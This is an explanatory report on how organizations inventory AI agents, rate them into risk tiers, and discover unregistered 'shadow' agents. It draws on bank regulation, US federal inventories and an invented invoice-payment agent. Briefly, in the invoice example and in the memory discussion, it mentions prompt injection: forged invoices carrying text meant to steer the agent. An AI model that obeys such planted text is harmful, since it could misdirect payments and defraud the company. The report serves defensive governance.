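# Inventories and Risk Tiers for AI Agents Inside Organizations

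## What an inventory and a risk tier are for

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works toward a goal set by a person, choosing and carrying out a series of steps with tools such as a database search or a payment function. Organizations use agents to help sales staff, prepare insurance approvals, investigate software faults and pay bills. As the number of agents grows, most organizations need a register, an inventory that lists every agent, the person responsible for it and the main facts about it. They also need to sort the agents by how much harm each could do. The usual way is to place each one in a risk tier, often one of three or four. Agents in the highest tier get the closest testing and review, while those in the lowest get a quick check.

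### Rationing scrutiny

Companies with more than 1,000 employees use an average of 12 agents, according to a survey that Techzine covered, and the researchers project 20 by 2027. The respondents were IT decision-makers, who can count only the agents they know about. Heavy users have far more. The bank BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", according to Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, and each one combines several agents, so the bank probably has hundreds in total. Microsoft itself had more than 100,000 agents in November 2025. By August 2026 it had hundreds of thousands, too many to review manually, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026).

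A small team can test twelve agents thoroughly. Suppose a thorough test takes one specialist two weeks. Testing 300 agents would then take 600 weeks, or about twelve specialists working for a year, and many of the agents would change during that year. Suppose instead that the organization sorts its agents first and finds that 30 could do serious harm, 90 moderate harm and 180 very little. It spends two weeks on each of the 30, two days on each of the 90, and an hour on each of the rest. The total falls to about 100 weeks, which two people can manage in a year.

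Automated tests would ease the problem if they could replace specialists, but in 2025 most teams still relied on people. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners working on 86 deployed systems. They found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation. Three quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark, because few existed for their tasks and new ones were hard to build. The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

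Microsoft's IT department assigns each agent one of four colours, which determines whether and when it is reviewed (Microsoft, 2026). The colour depends on the data the agent handles, how far its permissions reach, whether it can write as well as read, and how independently it acts. Green agents go live automatically. Yellow agents go live while reviewers are still examining them, so any fault the reviewers find may be in an agent already in use. Amber agents wait for approval, and red agents need a special exception.

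An agent wrongly placed in the lowest tier gets almost no testing, so testing is unlikely to expose the mistake. Agents are especially prone to this problem because their use changes. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), an agent may call new tools or read new data after a change of prompt or model, and its documented use can lag behind what it actually does. Even the lowest tier therefore needs some monitoring.

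A register would be useful even without tiers. Administrators at Microsoft use theirs to find agents that have no owner, duplicate another agent or sit unused, Redmond Channel Partner reported. A register also lets managers answer questions about all their agents at once. For example, if an outside provider withdraws an AI model, managers should be able to use the register to list every agent that runs on it, which they couldn't do by testing a single agent.

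### An invoice-payment agent

An invented example makes the rating schemes easier to compare. A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the agent looks up the supplier's record, the purchase order, the delivery note and past payments, using four read-only tools on the company's own systems. It uses a fifth read-only tool to check the supplier in an outside business directory. It then drafts an entry in the accounts and marks the invoice as matched, using two tools whose effects staff can reverse. A clerk reviews the draft and approves or refuses the payment. If the clerk approves, the agent uses its eighth tool to release the money from the company's bank account, and the company cannot count on getting it back.

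These eight tools cover all four severity classes that *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes for agents in financial institutions: reading internal data, reading external data, writing reversibly and writing irreversibly. An action is reversible to the extent that someone can undo it. Staff can usually correct errors made with seven of this agent's tools, but the eighth can lose money outright.

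The clerk is the main safeguard, but an imperfect one, because people tend to trust a system that is usually right, a habit called automation bias. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, suggests in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. A clerk who approves two hundred invoices in a morning and refuses none may have stopped reading them. Invoices also come from outsiders, and a forged one may contain text written to steer the agent, an attack called prompt injection.

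### The basic terms

IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent. An organization therefore has to choose its own definition before it starts a register, because the definition determines what the register includes. The working definitions below each have an example from the invoice agent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps, using tools, toward a goal | The software that matches invoices, drafts entries and releases payments |
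| Base model | The underlying AI model, often run by an outside provider, on which an agent runs | A commercial language model that the company pays to use |
| Tool | A function the agent can call | "Release payment" |
| Permission | What the agent's credentials allow it to read, change or execute, whether or not its task needs it | Its login opens every supplier's record, although each invoice concerns one supplier |
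| Autonomy level | How far the agent acts without a person approving or reviewing each action | It drafts entries alone, but a clerk approves every payment |
| Register | The organization's inventory of its AI systems and agents, with an owner and key facts for each | An entry that names the head of accounts as owner and lists the eight tools |
| Materiality | How much the organization or others would be affected if the agent went wrong | The company loses money to a fraudster, or an honest supplier goes unpaid |
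| Inherent risk | Risk from the agent's own design, complexity and data, before anyone counts the controls | The agent relies on documents from outsiders, some of them forged |
| Risk tier | A band of agents that call for similar scrutiny | The invoice agent sits in a higher band than an agent that only searches the staff handbook |
| Validation | Testing and critical review of whether the agent works as intended and where it fails, by people able to challenge its builders | A reviewer from another team feeds it duplicate and forged invoices |

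The meanings of materiality and inherent risk vary between schemes. For example, Narayanan and Nagaraj include the degree of human review in their inherent risk score, although many risk managers would treat that review as a control and leave it out of the score.

A risk tier applies to an agent, not to its base model. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), an agent that makes irreversible external payments with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same base model. A company that approved a base model once and then allowed every agent running on it without further review would miss this difference.

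Autonomy also varies independently of the tools. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. In the first and most cautious, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as making a payment. In the third, it asks only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, a person only observes and may audit the work afterwards. The invoice agent asks before every payment, so it fits the second degree. If the company let small invoices through without the clerk's approval, the agent would become more autonomous with the same eight tools.

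Tier numbers run in opposite directions in different schemes. Narayanan and Nagaraj use Tier 1 for the highest risk and Tier 3 for the lowest. Other three-tier schemes use Tier 3 for the highest risk. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a format for documenting the security risks of agents, also counts upward when it grades individual tools, with T4 and above marking high risk. A buyer who reads a supplier's "Tier 3" backwards could give the most dangerous agent the lightest check. The terms top tier, middle tier and bottom tier avoid this problem, and a register that uses numbers should name the scheme they come from.

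### From bank models to agents

The practice of listing and rating systems comes from banks, which use statistical models to set prices, approve loans and measure risk. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, told banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of models, match the rigour of validation to the models' complexity and materiality, and review each model at least once a year. US regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with guidance that does not cover agentic AI, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

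A credit-scoring model is typical of what the 2011 guidance covered. It takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as income and existing debts, and returns a number. A loan officer then acts on the number, or the bank applies a written rule to it. Validators can compare old scores with records of who later repaid. Their findings stay useful until someone changes the model or the applicants change.

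An agent acts on its own output, so its mistake can be a payment, a trade or a message to a customer. A person may still catch a wrong credit score before acting on it. A clerk checks the invoice agent's payments before they are made, but the agent can use the two tools that write to the accounts without anyone checking first.

An agent also picks its tools as it works. Given the same invoice twice, it might check the delivery note the first time and skip it the second. A validator sees only a sample of the routes an agent can take, and Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a single round of testing certifies only those routes.

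In a common arrangement, a supervising agent calls a specialist agent as it would any other tool. A purchasing agent in another department might send its invoices to the invoice agent this way. The purchasing agent's owner would then depend on software that another team configured and could change, and the combination could fail even if each agent passed its own tests.

Finally, the organization often doesn't control the base model. In 17 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, the agent used a closed model from an outside developer. Some teams found that newer models broke their agents' workflows, and had to keep old models running alongside the new ones. A provider can also update a model on its own schedule, so an agent may end up running on a different model from the one it was validated with, even though nobody in the organization has changed anything.

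Narayanan and Nagaraj go somewhat too far in concluding that the traditional inventory, which staff fill in and update from time to time, is the wrong instrument for agents. The 2011 guidance already called for banks to validate their use of vendors' models, record when one model feeds another, and consider the combined risk of all their models. Many agents are also less autonomous than Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest. Pan and colleagues found that 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, although that figure describes 2025. An agent with a fixed sequence of steps and read-only tools is fairly similar to a credit-scoring model, but one that runs for hours and directs other agents is very different, so an organization has to look at each agent to know which kind it has.

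### The working cycle

Most of the schemes can be fitted into one sequence of work:

1. Find. The organization searches its systems for agents, including those that staff set up without telling anyone.
2. Record. Each agent gets an entry in the register and an owner. The invoice agent's entry lists its base model, its eight tools and the clerk's approval.
3. Rate. The owner or a risk team uses the recorded facts to judge how much harm the agent could do, and places it in a tier.
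4. Validate. People who did not build the agent test it, as deeply as the tier requires.
5. Approve. Someone with the authority to refuse decides whether the agent may run, and on what conditions. For the invoice agent, one obvious condition is that the clerk goes on approving every payment.
6. Monitor. Staff compare what the agent does in daily use with what the approver agreed to.
7. Rate again. The organization returns to the rating on a set date, or sooner if the agent changes or monitoring turns up something unexpected.

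Rating comes before validation because it determines how much validation the agent gets. It therefore has to rely on facts that are easy to collect, such as the list of tools, and some of those facts will be wrong. For example, the validators might discover that the invoice agent's login also lets it edit suppliers' bank details. That is a defect to fix, but it also means the original rating was based on a less dangerous agent, so the agent should go back to step 3.

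Narayanan and Nagaraj use a shorter cycle of discovery, registration, validation and monitoring, and rate agents during registration. They argue that each phase addresses a failure the others do not. For example, an organization that only discovers agents has no rules for how to treat them, and one that only tests them before release learns nothing about their behaviour afterwards. Their cycle has no separate approval phase, so an agent that passes the tests for its tier may run. This saves time for low-risk agents but leaves out a decision that the invoice agent needs. A test can show how often the agent proposes a wrong payment, but a person still has to decide how many wrong payments the company can accept.

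Agents also need a different pace of review. The 2011 guidance set a yearly review as the minimum and called for validation of material changes, which suited models that banks mostly changed themselves. An agent may get a new tool in an afternoon, and its provider may replace the base model without asking the organization. A yearly review will catch neither change in time, so the people who add tools and manage suppliers need to know that such changes can mean the agent has to be rated again.

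## What an agent register records

### The unit of entry

An organization must first decide what one entry in its register stands for. It could be a use, such as paying invoices, or an agent, a base model, or a platform on which staff build agents. The choice greatly affects the register's size. The Singaporean bank DBS runs over 2,000 AI models across more than 430 uses, according to Frontier Enterprise's *DBS’s approach to AI at scale*, so it would need almost five times as many entries for models as for uses. Vendors also use the term "use case" variously to mean a business workflow, a model instance or a deployed agent, according to NHI Management Group, which publishes advice on the accounts that software uses.

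US federal agencies keep one entry per use. Their instructions, *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), define a use as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency carry out its mission, make decisions or benefit the public. This works well for a public list of what the government does with AI, but less well for controlling agents, because an entry for "paying supplier invoices" could cover one agent or five. If a company replaced its invoice agent with one that paid small bills without involving a clerk, the entry might stay the same.

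One entry per base model hides even more, because the invoice agent would share an entry with every harmless agent running on the same model.

Many companies also let staff build their own agents on a commercial platform by typing instructions and connecting files. If employees have built 300 agents this way, a single entry for the platform could cover the supplier's contract and the security settings, but it would not show that one of the agents reads salary records. If 280 of the agents were near-identical copies of a meeting summarizer, separate entries for all 300 would make reviewers read the same facts 280 times. A sensible compromise is one entry for the summarizer, with a list of everyone who runs a copy, and a separate entry for any copy with extra tools, data or users.

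For most purposes, a register works best with one entry per agent, because tools, permissions and autonomy are attributes of the agent. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, a guide for IT managers, recommends listing agents separately from the models they run on and the applications that host them. Each agent's entry can then link to entries for its model and its use.

An agent may start a sub-agent to do part of a task and shut it down a minute later. If the invoice agent started one to read each long contract, a hundred might come and go in a day, and a weekly scan would probably find none of them. The register can cover them in the main agent's entry, by recording whether that agent may create sub-agents, how many may run at once and which tools they may use. Logs can record each sub-agent individually.

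### The invoice agent's entry

This is the full entry for the invoice-payment agent when the company first registers it, before anyone has rated or tested it. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AG-0142 |
| Owner | Head of accounts; the accounts payable manager is the deputy |
| Builder | Finance systems team |
| Purpose | Match invoices to orders and deliveries, draft accounting entries, release approved payments |
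| Scope | Invoices from suppliers already on file; no payroll, tax or staff expenses |
| Base model | Commercial language model on the provider's servers; provider's name and exact version |
| Instructions | Version 7, in the finance team's code repository, with a hash (a short code computed from the text) |
| Tools that only read | Supplier record, purchase order, delivery note, past payments, outside business directory |
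| Tools with reversible effects | Draft an entry in the accounts, mark an invoice as matched |
| Tools with irreversible effects | Release a payment |
| Permissions | Own account with short-lived credentials; can read every supplier's record, write draft entries and release payments |
| Data | Invoices, addresses and bank details, including personal data of self-employed suppliers |
| Memory | Keeps nothing from one invoice to the next |
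| Autonomy level | Drafts entries and marks invoices alone; a clerk approves every payment |
| Sub-agents | May not create any |
| Dependencies | Needs the invoice mailbox, purchasing system and bank connection; the monthly accounts rely on its entries; no links to other agents yet |
| Tier | None yet; the rater will enter both the tier and the name of the scheme |
| Validation status | No tests yet; may run only on test data |
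| Exceptions to policy | None |
| Expiry date | None yet; at most one year after approval |

### What each field is for

Every entry needs an owner, because someone has to answer for the agent, pay for repairs and decide when to retire it. Large organizations often name several people. In mid-2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how selected banks managed AI. It reported in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) that the banks' inventories generally covered owners, sponsors, users, developers and validators. Naming a role as well as a person helps when the person leaves.

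A written purpose and scope help managers decide whether a proposed use needs a new approval. For example, MAS says a bank should not assume that its approval of AI for one jurisdiction extends to another, where the data may differ and the AI may perform worse. Likewise, if the head of accounts wants the invoice agent to process staff expenses, the written scope shows that nobody has approved this.

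The register should list the base model's exact version as well as its name, because a fault may affect only one version. For models from outside suppliers, some banks also record the endpoints, which are the network addresses their software uses to reach the model. The agent's instructions need a version too, because rewriting them can change its behaviour as much as replacing the model can. Staff can check whether the instructions have changed by recording a hash, a code computed from the text that changes if someone alters it.

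Raters use the list of tools to judge how much harm the agent could do. Security staff compare the agent's permissions with its purpose and remove any the task does not need. The invoice agent's login opens every supplier's record, so staff might restrict it to the supplier named on the current invoice.

The fields that MAS found in common use at banks include the type of output, such as a customer's credit score, but not tools or permissions. That was reasonable in 2024, when the banks' generative AI was at an early stage and mostly helped staff with their own work. For an agent, it would leave out the most important fact, which is what the agent can do. If an entry gave the invoice agent's output as "payment decision", a reader wouldn't know that the agent can send the money.

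Privacy staff need the data field to decide which legal duties apply. The register should list memory on its own line, and IF4IT treats it as a separate source of risk. If the invoice agent remembered earlier invoices, text that a fraudster hid in one might affect how it treated the next supplier.

The autonomy field has to show exactly where a person steps in, because a reader could not tell from a general phrase such as "human in the loop" which of the invoice agent's actions the clerk approves. Staff can use the dependencies field to see whom to warn when something fails. This field matters most when agents rely on one another.

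Anyone planning to use the agent can check its tier and validation status to see whether it may run and under what conditions. Exceptions should be recorded alongside them, because an agent may be approved only because of a waiver. An expiry date is also worth adding, though MAS does not list it as a field. Without one, the company may stop using an agent and forget about it while its login still works.

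Each extra field can also go out of date. IF4IT suggests its fields as a baseline that organizations can adopt in stages. A company with hundreds of agents could begin by recording each agent's owner, purpose, data, tools, permissions and autonomy level, which are enough for a first risk rating. It could then require the full entry only for agents in the middle and top tiers.

### A table or a generated register

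The simplest register is a table that someone updates every few months. Suppose that on 2 January a developer gives the invoice agent a ninth tool, which edits suppliers' bank details. If the next update is at the end of March, the register will until then list only eight tools, none of which can change where payments go.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose generating the register automatically, an approach they call Inventory-as-Code. It relies on configuration files, in which developers set out an agent's model, instructions and tools in a format that software can read. There are four phases:

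1. Discovery. A program scans the files whenever someone saves a change to the shared repository, and also on a fixed schedule. It collects the model's provider and version, the tools, a hash of the instructions and the names of any systems the agent depends on.
2. Registration. The program gives each agent an identifier, calculates its tier and links it to the systems it depends on. If one of these is not in the register, a person has to review the agent before it can count as validated.
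3. Validation gate. The agent must pass the tests for its tier before it runs anywhere outside development. The program logs the date, the version of the tests and the hash of the instructions, so it is clear which version of the agent passed.
4. Monitoring. The program follows the agent in use and changes its status if its behaviour drifts, if an agent it depends on fails, or if the provider changes the base model.

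Unlike a table, the register controls the agents. An agent without a "validated" status cannot run, even if developers have already installed it. The program also compares the agent's current instructions with the registered hash and suspends the agent if they differ. By default, it checks top-tier agents at every run, middle-tier agents daily and bottom-tier agents weekly, so an unapproved edit to a bottom-tier agent could go unnoticed for a week.

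Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the hash, just as adding a dangerous order does. Either edit would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone until a reviewer cleared it, so the company would need reviewers who can respond within hours.

Discovery also requires a file to scan. An employee may build an agent through the menus of a commercial product, which keeps the settings on the supplier's servers. Another may run a script on a laptop, and a supplier may add an agent to software that the company already uses. The scan would find none of these, and the validation gate could not stop them, because they start without passing through it. The organization has to look for these unapproved agents by other means.

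Even a complete file lists the tools that developers meant to provide, while the agent's login may allow more. It also cannot settle questions of judgement, such as how much harm the agent could do. Narayanan and Nagaraj themselves want a business manager to score that harm and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the score. The most practical arrangement is therefore for software to fill in the model, instructions and tools, and for people to supply the owner, purpose and possible harm.

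Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their proposal only in a simulation with 17 invented agents, synthetic data and no language model. It tested what happens when one agent fails and whether the monitor detects drift. Because the simulation began with a complete list of agents, it did not test how many real agents the scan would find.

### Agent identities as a source

Most organizations already have an access system, which holds an account for each employee and controls what that account can open. If each agent has its own account, the same system can supply the register with the account's creation date, its permissions and when the agent last signed in. The system is a better source for permissions than a developer's description because it enforces them.

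Staff can also compare the register with the access system's list of agent accounts. If the access system holds 210 agent accounts and the register has 180 entries, each for an agent with its own account, at least 30 agents are missing from the register. An entry with no matching account may describe a retired agent or one that never launched. An account with no sign-ins for six months may belong to an agent that nobody needs, and the agent's owner can decide whether to close the account.

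NHI Management Group recommends recording how each agent signs in, because the risk depends on the method. A static credential works like a password that never changes, so a thief could use it until someone noticed and cancelled it. A stolen short-lived token might expire within the hour. With delegated access, the agent acts with a particular person's permissions. If the invoice agent worked through the clerk's account, the payment log might show the clerk's name against both the request and the approval. Nobody could then prove that a person had approved the payment, which is a good reason to give the agent its own account.

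Accounts are an imperfect guide to agents. Several agents may share one account, and an agent on a supplier's platform may have no account in the company's own system. An account also shows little about an agent's purpose, because permission to release payments looks the same whether the agent pays suppliers or refunds customers.

### How banks keep inventories

MAS found that most of the banks in the 2024 review had software for their AI inventories, while a few still used spreadsheets, which are more likely to be out of date. The banks typically listed AI models in their existing model inventories, with extra tags or fields to mark them as AI. Most had written down what the inventory should include, who maintains it and how to update it.

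Deciding what counts as AI was harder, because even widely accepted definitions are ambiguous. Banks usually gave the decision to the staff who already managed the risks of ordinary models. Some built online tools to help departments classify their systems consistently.

A few banks used the inventory to control work as well as record it. They tracked each system from development to retirement and set checkpoints between stages. These checkpoints resemble the validation gate in Inventory-as-Code, though the banks did not claim to run everything automatically. One bank built an inventory of uses that drew on its model inventory and on separate records of data, technology and operations. Staff could look up a use and see the models and controls behind it, so the bank did not have to choose a single unit of entry. MAS set out to collect good practices from selected banks, so its findings are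 more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of what a typical bank does.

More detailed guidance followed in March 2026, when Project MindForge, an industry group led by MAS, released a toolkit with case studies from DBS and other firms. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reported that 24 banks, insurers, investment firms and other partners developed it. MindForge had earlier published a handbook for executives with 17 recommendations. According to the law firm Linklaters, these include being able to record and maintain core information on AI uses. The more practical handbook of March 2026 covers inventories together with finding AI and assessing its materiality, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that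 MAS's own guidelines for all financial institutions take effect in October 2027.

The MindForge handbook also covers AI inside purchased software. A supplier may add AI to a product the bank already uses, or change the AI in it, without telling the bank. According to Fintech News Singapore, the handbook advises banks to find out which current suppliers provide AI and to ask them directly whether their products contain it, especially when a contract comes up for renewal. The handbook includes a template called an AI Card, on which suppliers describe a model's intended use, limits, monitoring and training data, although they often refuse to disclose the training data. Banks can also add a contract clause that obliges suppliers to announce new AI features and major changes, which would help keep the base model field accurate.

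The Australian Government's guide *AI systems register* advises organizations of all kinds to list the AI features inside common software packages. An agent register should mainly cover the features that can act. A spreadsheet program that only suggests formulas needs little attention, but one that can send emails on its own should have an entry.

### How accurate inventories are

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the US government, whose agencies must list their AI uses every year. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the lists from 23 civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, about 200 of them in operation, and the other three reported none.

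Only five of the 20 inventories had comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors. Some omitted required facts, such as whether a project was still in planning, and two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory in response to the audit, but GAO found that it still had gaps.

These inventories list AI uses, few of which were agents in 2022, so a company's agent register may have a different error rate. A company can check its own systems more easily than a government can check dozens of agencies. But an agent's tools and instructions change more often than the purpose of a government project, so its entry can become wrong in more ways.

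Yearly updates are also too slow when use is growing quickly. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO found that the AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Those involving generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. If most of the increase was actual growth in use, the 2023 lists were missing nearly half of the agencies' uses by the time the 2024 lists replaced them.

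Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. The newest inventory contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, of which 1,818 are in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started listing research projects that it used to leave out.

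Even the overall growth rate is uncertain. Global Government Forum puts it at 105%, starting from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop puts it at nearly 70%. The lower figure fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. A company that reports a growing number of agents to its board should therefore say whether it has changed how it counts them.

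FedScoop reported that some agencies also failed to give their uses the required permanent identifiers. Without them, it is hard to tell a new use from a renamed one. Agencies must also keep retired uses on the list, marked as retired. These made up about 9% of the 2025 inventory. An agent register should follow both rules. If a payment from last year turns out to be fraudulent, investigators will need the entry for the agent that made it, even if the company has since replaced that agent.

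The most serious errors are missing uses. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk. It kept an internal list in 2024 but did not publish it, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation, ExecutiveGov reported. That year Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency had not reported certain uses, although it had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect loan fraud. The agency's first public inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses. GAO's 2023 audit checked agencies' reports against the reporting rules, which can reveal blank fields but is unlikely to reveal uses that nobody entered.

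## Shadow AI and how unregistered agents are found

Shadow AI is AI that people use for work without their organization's approval or knowledge. It isn't in the register, so nobody rates, tests or reviews it. Some of it can do little harm, but some can do as much harm as the most powerful registered agent.

### Four kinds of shadow AI

All four kinds could turn up in one accounts department. The most familiar is a public chatbot. A clerk might paste in an invoice and ask whether it looks genuine. The chatbot only answers, so the main danger is that confidential data leaves the company. A clear rule about what data staff can share would help more than a register entry for every conversation.

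Another clerk might install an agent on a work laptop and tell it to clear a backlog of invoices. The agent acts with the clerk's permissions, so if the clerk can release payments, the agent can too. It could do everything the registered invoice agent does, without anyone approving each payment. Such agents range from commercial products to home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

A third employee might build an invoice agent on a company-approved platform and never register it. Microsoft reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents, and that non-technical employees built many of these agents with tools that need little or no programming. Someone who builds an agent from the menus of an approved product may reasonably assume that the approval covers the agent too.

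Finally, the supplier of the company's accounting software may add an agent in an update. The software can then act in ways nobody has assessed, even though no employee has broken a rule or built anything. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers who had seen suppliers switch on AI features in this way. One complained that update notices mentioned AI only in small print.

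### How common it is

The best survey evidence concerns chatbots and similar tools. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, using representative sampling. The workplace results come from the more than 32,000 workers among them, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded the research, but the university team ran it independently.

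KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work on a regular basis, including those who used it only every few months. Weekly or daily users made up 31% of employees. Among employees who used AI at work, 44% said they had broken their employer's policies or guidelines with it, including 13% who had done so only rarely. Since 27% of employees never used AI at work, the rule-breakers made up about a third of all employees. Of those who used AI, 61% had at some point avoided revealing it.

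These are self-reports, and people tend to understate behaviour that others might disapprove of, even in an anonymous survey. Employees also can't report breaking a rule they don't know about, and 19% did not know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. But a breach could be as minor as using the wrong tool to tidy up an email. The survey shows that rule-breaking was common two years ago, but not how much harm it did. It also asked about AI tools in general, so it provides very little evidence about agents.

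Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) gives a more recent figure that does concern agents. It reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work. However, SecurityBrief UK reported that the number comes from a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, so it is too weak to use as a measure of employees in general. The respondents either answered for themselves, and they are an unusual group of employees, or estimated their colleagues' use, which people often hide.

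The 2026 edition of IBM's yearly data breach study covers 602 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 43% of these organizations had incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) instead describes the 43% as a share of security incidents. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches in the study.

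Every organization in the study had already had a breach, so the study cannot show how much shadow AI raises the chance of one. For that, researchers would also need to know how common shadow AI is in companies that had no breach. The extra cost of about $400,000 does not prove that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive either, because the companies with shadow AI might also be larger or hold more valuable data. Researchers extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records.

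The rise from 20% to 43% compares two different groups of organizations. Better detection could explain some of it, but the share that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. The Ponemon Institute carried out the study, but IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed it, and sells the kind of security products the findings support. The figures are reasonable evidence that shadow AI is often involved in breaches, but they do not separate agents from chatbots, and the $5.39 million is not a reliable predictor of an individual company's losses.

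### The search for shadow agents

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied agents more directly, interviewing 32 people at 27 Australian critical infrastructure organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organizations were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Most of the interviewees were executives or senior managers.

At 26 of the 27 organizations, interviewees described unapproved use of public AI tools as common. One interviewee estimated that 80% or 90% of people did it. Staff used chatbots to draft reports, summarize regulations and help write code. At one organization, software that monitors for sensitive data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The only organization that reported no shadow AI said it had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively.

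Nobody reported a shadow agent, and several interviewees were confident that their organization had none. "It's just chat," one of them said.

Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (February 2026) reported that employees had installed hundreds of agents on company computers using OpenClaw, a free program for running agents that can execute commands and change files. Bitdefender sells security software and drew on data from its business customers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites another vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments. Half of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a small program that gives agents extra tools, and some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. An MCP server is only a sign that someone may be running an agent, and many of the agents may have had approval.

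Timing probably explains part of the difference. OpenClaw had gone viral by 3 February 2026, when *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (Ullrich, 2026) described how to find it. Managers interviewed in December were less likely to have come across it than those interviewed in March or April. But no shadow agents came up in the later interviews either, so timing doesn't explain all of the difference.

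The sector probably matters too, because water and energy companies work under strict security rules and are likely to employ fewer programmers than the software firms where coding agents first spread. Bitdefender also did not say how many machines it checked. If one machine in 2,000 had an OpenClaw agent, most of the 27 organizations would have had one or none, because 25 of them had no more than 5,000 employees.

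The most important difference is that Bitdefender's software examined machines, while the managers could report only what they had noticed. The managers' monitoring mostly looked for visits to public AI services and uploads of company data, which is a good way to find chatbots, but the interviews suggest that it could miss more elaborate systems. One manager described staff who built their own AI tools for searching documents, which the organization discovered only when the builders wanted to share them. Others mentioned administrators who could install anything they liked. Managers might never have noticed an employee who kept an agent private.

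The interviews are therefore strong evidence that chatbot use was widespread, but weak evidence that there were no agents. Canale and Soulis cannot settle the question, because they tested a way of finding agents and did not count how many agents companies have. They do explain why ordinary monitoring would miss some of them.

They also argue that shadow agents could multiply faster than earlier kinds of unapproved software, because an agent can build new tools, including other agents. In their model, an organization removes a share δ of its unapproved tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agents that can build others, and each of these builds σ new tools a month. The total grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. For example, if a fifth of the tools are agents and each builds one new tool every two months, σφ is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10% a month. If a company removes 5% of its unapproved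 tools each month, the total would keep growing, but if it removes 15%, the total would eventually level off. Nobody has measured σ, so the model shows only that such growth is possible. It also shows why finding tools matters, since a company can't deliberately remove a tool it hasn't found.

### Where to look

**Network logs** show which outside services the company's computers contact. Security staff can compare these services with a catalogue of known AI services. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes a similar method of looking for computers that request the address of OpenClaw's website. Network logs are good for finding public chatbots but less useful for finding agents, because they show that a laptop contacted an AI provider but not which program did so. An approved assistant and a clerk's home-made agent look the same in the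 logs if they use the same provider. The logs also miss AI models that run entirely on a laptop, and often miss laptops used outside the company's network.

**Login grants** are records of the outside apps that employees have connected to their work accounts. When an employee clicks "allow", the company's sign-on system typically records the app, the person and the access it received. The access details are especially helpful for rating risk, because an app that can send email in someone's name is more dangerous than one that can only read a calendar. The records don't include tools that employees use through personal accounts, or agents that run on a laptop where the employee is already signed in.

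**Spending records**, such as expense claims and company card statements, can reveal AI subscriptions. They usually identify the buyer, so someone can ask what the tool is for. But they miss free tools, and KPMG found that 70% of employees who used AI at work relied on those. Only 18% paid for public tools themselves. A new AI feature in software the company already pays for may also not appear as a separate charge.

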